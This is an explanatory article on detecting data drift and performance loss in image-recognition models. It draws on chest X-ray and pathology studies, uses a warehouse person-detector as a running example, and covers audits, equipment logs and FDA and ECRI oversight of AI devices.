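A monitor of image statistics compares a batch of new images with a reference batch from a period when the detector worked well. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, did this with chest X-rays. They took 200 reference images and 200 new ones, converted each into a list of features, and measured the distance between the two averages:

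$$D=\left\lVert\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varphi(x_i)-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\varphi(x'_j)\right\rVert^2$$

Here $\varphi(x)$ is the list of features for image $x$, and $n$ is 200. To learn how large $D$ can be by chance, they shuffled the 400 images into two random groups 999 times and recalculated $D$ each time. If no shuffle gives a distance as large as the real one, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. With a suitable choice of $\varphi$, this distance approximates the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

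Rabanser and colleagues compared many tests of this kind in 2019. According to Badea and colleagues' summary of that work, a test's power to detect a shift depends on the type of shift, the features and the number of dimensions. A monitor that reliably detects one kind of change may therefore rarely detect another.

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) showed in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* that such tests can need many images. They used 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group and a classifier for 14 findings. To simulate drift, they replaced part of a sample with images from one group of patients. With 4,000 images in each sample, their most sensitive monitor detected the change when 5% of the sample was replaced with images from patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 it needed 30%. For extra male patients it needed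 40%, and with 500 images in each sample it did not detect that change at all. A large hospital may take 4,000 X-rays in days, but a small one needs months.

Kore and colleagues also tested the monitor on real drift, the arrival of COVID-19 in March 2020, using samples of 500. The monitor detected the change after a delay, while the classifier's average AUC hardly moved. The stable AUC is weak evidence that the classifier remained accurate, because software had extracted the reference labels from radiologists' reports, and the researchers warn that drift can distort such labels as well.

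### Why a daily average misses a runner

A format change affects every frame, so it moves a daily average by its full amount. A runner who is visible for 1.6 seconds affects about one frame in 54,000:

$$\text{shift in the daily average}=\delta\times\frac{1.6}{86{,}400}\approx0.00002\,\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the amount by which the affected frames differ from normal ones. Suppose the monitor tracks sharpness in units of its normal variation between frames, and the daily average normally varies by 0.1 units. If the new recorder lowers sharpness by one unit, the average moves by ten times its normal daily variation, enough to set off any reasonable alarm. If the runner's frames differ by ten units, which is extreme, the average moves by less than 0.0002 units, about a five-hundredth of its normal variation. More footage from the same day doesn't help, since it also adds frames without a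 runner.

To notice short events, a monitor has to score short pieces of video and keep the highest scores instead of averaging them. An out-of-distribution score measures how far an image or clip lies from the reference images. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d(x)=\sqrt{(\varphi(x)-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\varphi(x)-\mu)}$$

The monitor scores each clip by the distance between its features and the average reference features $\mu$, using their covariance $\Sigma$ to give more weight to differences in directions that normally vary little. A day contains 8,640 ten-second clips, so if one ordinary clip in 1,000 exceeds the alarm level, reviewers get about nine false alarms a day, which they could manage. However, a distant runner fills so little of the frame that a score for the whole picture may barely change. The monitor works better if it scores only the moving parts, or if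 it saves every clip in which something moves fast and the detector finds no person.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* combines scores for single images with control charts, a factory technique that raises an alarm when a measurement leaves its usual range. In two-month simulations with 100 images a day, the method could detect a change from chest X-rays to other X-rays, from adults to children, and from one source of images to another. These changes are all lasting, but at the warehouse, a sample of 100 random frames a day would have only about one chance in 540 of including any frame of a 1.6-second run.

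### Estimating accuracy without labels

Image statistics show that something has changed but not whether the detector has got worse. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), Garg and colleagues proposed estimating accuracy at a new site from confidence scores. Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 reference images correctly. The method finds the confidence level that 950 of those images exceed. If only 880 of 1,000 new images exceed it, the estimated accuracy at the new site is 88%.

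The estimate is good only if confidence falls as errors rise. In Sharma and Tapadiva's tests of blood-cell images, confidence exceeded accuracy by a wide margin after the laboratory changed, so this method could have overestimated accuracy. The method is also harder to apply to detectors, because a person the detector misses has no box and therefore no confidence score to count.

Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested both kinds of monitor on a model that looks for tumours in tissue images. They used images from three hospitals with one type of scanner as the reference and drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each of two other hospitals, which had different scanners. The confidence index is

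$$C=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|p_i-0.5\right|$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of a tumour in image $i$. The index is 0 if the model is undecided about every image and 1 if it is certain about every image.

| Change from the reference | Hospital with the Hamamatsu scanner | Hospital with the Philips scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum mean discrepancy | About 25 times normal variation | About 25 times normal variation |
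| Mahalanobis distance | About 130 times | About 270 times |
| Confidence index | Down 0.05 to 0.06 | Up 0.09 to 0.12 |
| AUC | Down 0.23 to 0.25 | Up 0.03 to 0.06 |

The image statistics would have raised an alarm at both hospitals, but the model got worse at only one, and that hospital's images had changed less by the Mahalanobis distance. The confidence index moved in the right direction both times. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the 20 batches from each hospital share a scanner and a staining procedure, so the study's 40 batches amount to two independent cases.

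Every batch also contained equal numbers of tumour and normal images. At a warehouse, by contrast, average confidence depends on how many people pass and how far they are from the camera, so the average on a quiet Sunday could wrongly suggest that the detector is failing. A site could reduce this problem by comparing Sundays only with other Sundays, or by tracking confidence in a few staged crossings repeated every month.

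### Drift without harm, and harm without visible drift

A large change in the images can leave a model's answers untouched because the model ignores most of what its backbone computes. Let $h$ be the backbone's features and let the final layer compute the outputs $z=Wh+b$. If a change $\delta$ in the features satisfies $W\delta=0$, then

$$W(h+\delta)+b=Wh+b$$

and every output stays the same. Badea and colleagues studied two chest X-ray classifiers with 1,024 features and 18 outputs, seven of them inactive. That leaves 1,013 independent directions in which the features can move without changing any output. The team deliberately moved the features in such directions six times. The feature monitor raised an alarm every time, while a monitor of five outputs never did. Both were right about what they measured.

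The difference was smaller but still large with real image changes. The team altered the X-rays in 30 ways, such as changing their contrast, blur, noise or resolution. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. Both had false-alarm rates of 3% to 7% on unaltered images. A site that treated every feature alarm as a failure would waste a lot of time, and staff might start to ignore the alarms.

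The reverse also happened in a follow-up with two newer networks, where Badea and colleagues shifted the features just enough to add a constant to all five outputs. The four larger shifts made the predicted probabilities worse. The output monitor detected all four, but the feature monitor detected none, because the change was small compared with the normal variation in the features. The feature monitor had detected 83% of such shifts in the original classifiers, so which shifts it misses depends on the network.

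A monitor without labels cannot detect some harm. A concept shift, such as a new rule that seated drivers count as people, makes some answers wrong without changing the frames or the outputs. Similarly, if forklifts start using the aisle at the times when people run, the same misses become more dangerous.

The best warning signal also depends on which measure of performance matters. Badea and colleagues tested how well each signal predicted the drop in performance under a type of image change that was not used to fit the prediction. For the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, the shift in average predicted probability was the best predictor, with 54% less error than a simple baseline. For the loss in AUC, the same signal did 63% worse than the baseline, and a feature-based signal did best. This ranking may not hold elsewhere, because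 the main classifiers were weak, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, and all the image changes were synthetic. A site that runs a detector at a fixed threshold should test whether its monitor predicts misses at that threshold, since those matter most there.

### Audits and equipment logs

An audit supplies the labels that automatic monitors lack. A reviewer watches randomly chosen clips, including ones in which the detector reported nobody, and counts the misses. This gives an unbiased estimate of the average miss rate, but a random sample seldom includes rare conditions. If one person a week runs across the aisle and the reviewer watches 200 random one-minute clips a month, a month's audit has only about a 2% chance of including a runner. The site therefore also needs to review clips selected by criteria such as fast movement, darkness or an out-of-distribution alarm. It should report those results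 separately, because including them would distort the average.

Kore and colleagues describe how an audit can go wrong when it keeps a fixed mix of cases. Suppose the warehouse audits 90 crossings by day and 10 by night each month, which was the right mix in summer. The detector misses 2% of people by day and 20% by night, so the audit gives an overall miss rate of 3.8%. In winter, half the crossings are at night and the true rate is 11%, but the audit still gives 3.8%. A monitor that tracks the share of dark frames would show that the mix needs updating.

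Reviewers make mistakes too, especially when most clips show an empty aisle. Staff can measure this by adding staged crossings to the review queue and counting how many the reviewers notice. If reviewers notice 80% of the staged crossings and find four real ones that the model missed, the model probably missed about five in the audited clips.

An equipment log can reveal a change of format sooner than any statistical test. It should record the date and settings of every change to the camera, recorder, network and detection software. Video files usually state their codec, resolution and frame rate, so software can compare these with the list from the acceptance test and raise an alarm at the first value not on it. In Aberdeen, the image metadata showed the exact dates of the software upgrades, but the team looked at it only after the recall rates had jumped.

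Statistical drift tests remain useful as a backup to a log of equipment changes. In *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*, a drift test on chest X-rays was most sensitive to a sudden change of equipment manufacturer. Its p-value was 0.41 without a change and below 0.001 with one, and the model's AUC fell as well. A log entry would have revealed the new manufacturer without a test, but somebody may forget to make the entry, and a firmware update can change the image without changing the file's metadata.

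When the log shows a change, the site can replay its staged crossings through the new recorder and compare the results with the old ones. Replay does not test the camera, so a few live crossings are also worthwhile. Neither test covers conditions that nobody staged, such as the crowded goal line at Aston Villa.

### What regulators ask for

Regulation of this kind of monitoring is furthest along for medical devices, but much of it is still in draft. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which AI devices companies may sell to hospitals. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), open until 1 December 2025, the FDA asked how organisations measure these devices' performance in real use. The questions covered metrics, data sources, the balance between expert review and automatic monitoring, the triggers for closer evaluation and the response when performance declines. The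 FDA noted that developers evaluate many devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. It also said the consultation was neither draft nor final guidance, so it created no new duties.

In 2026 the FDA gave a contract on the same subject to ECRI, a nonprofit that works on health care safety. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reported on 18 November that ECRI was looking for US hospitals to help develop a way to measure AI devices over time. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, gave no timetable, contract value or names of hospitals. ECRI (2026) formally announced the award on 3 December. It now also accepts reports about AI through its existing network for reporting problems with medical devices, and has begun to receive them. Hospitals could use such a network to warn others that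 run the same checkpoint.

The FDA's guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, including monitoring after sale, has been a draft since January 2025, and the agency put the final version on its lower-priority list for the 2026 fiscal year. MedTech Dive reported in April 2026 that the head of the agency's device centre still planned to issue it and had said that developers should validate AI in the population that will use it. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has now moved it to the top-priority list for the 2027 fiscal year. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for views on monitoring them after sale.

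None of this applies to a warehouse, but a buyer can put the same questions into a contract. Schabacker advised hospitals to ask who else uses a device and whether those settings are comparable, and to demand a description of the data behind it, similar to a nutrition label. For the warehouse, the label would list the longest blur and strongest compression the supplier had tested the detector on.

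According to Health Data Management, Schabacker also urged buyers to decide in advance who has the authority to take a device offline. They need to establish who can override it immediately, who decides whether to suspend it across a whole unit, and who decides when it is safe to use again. At the warehouse, a night supervisor who sees the detector miss a walker needs permission to switch to a backup, such as a marshal at the crossing or a walking-pace limit for forklifts. Without a backup, the supervisor must either stop deliveries or rely on a detector that has just failed.
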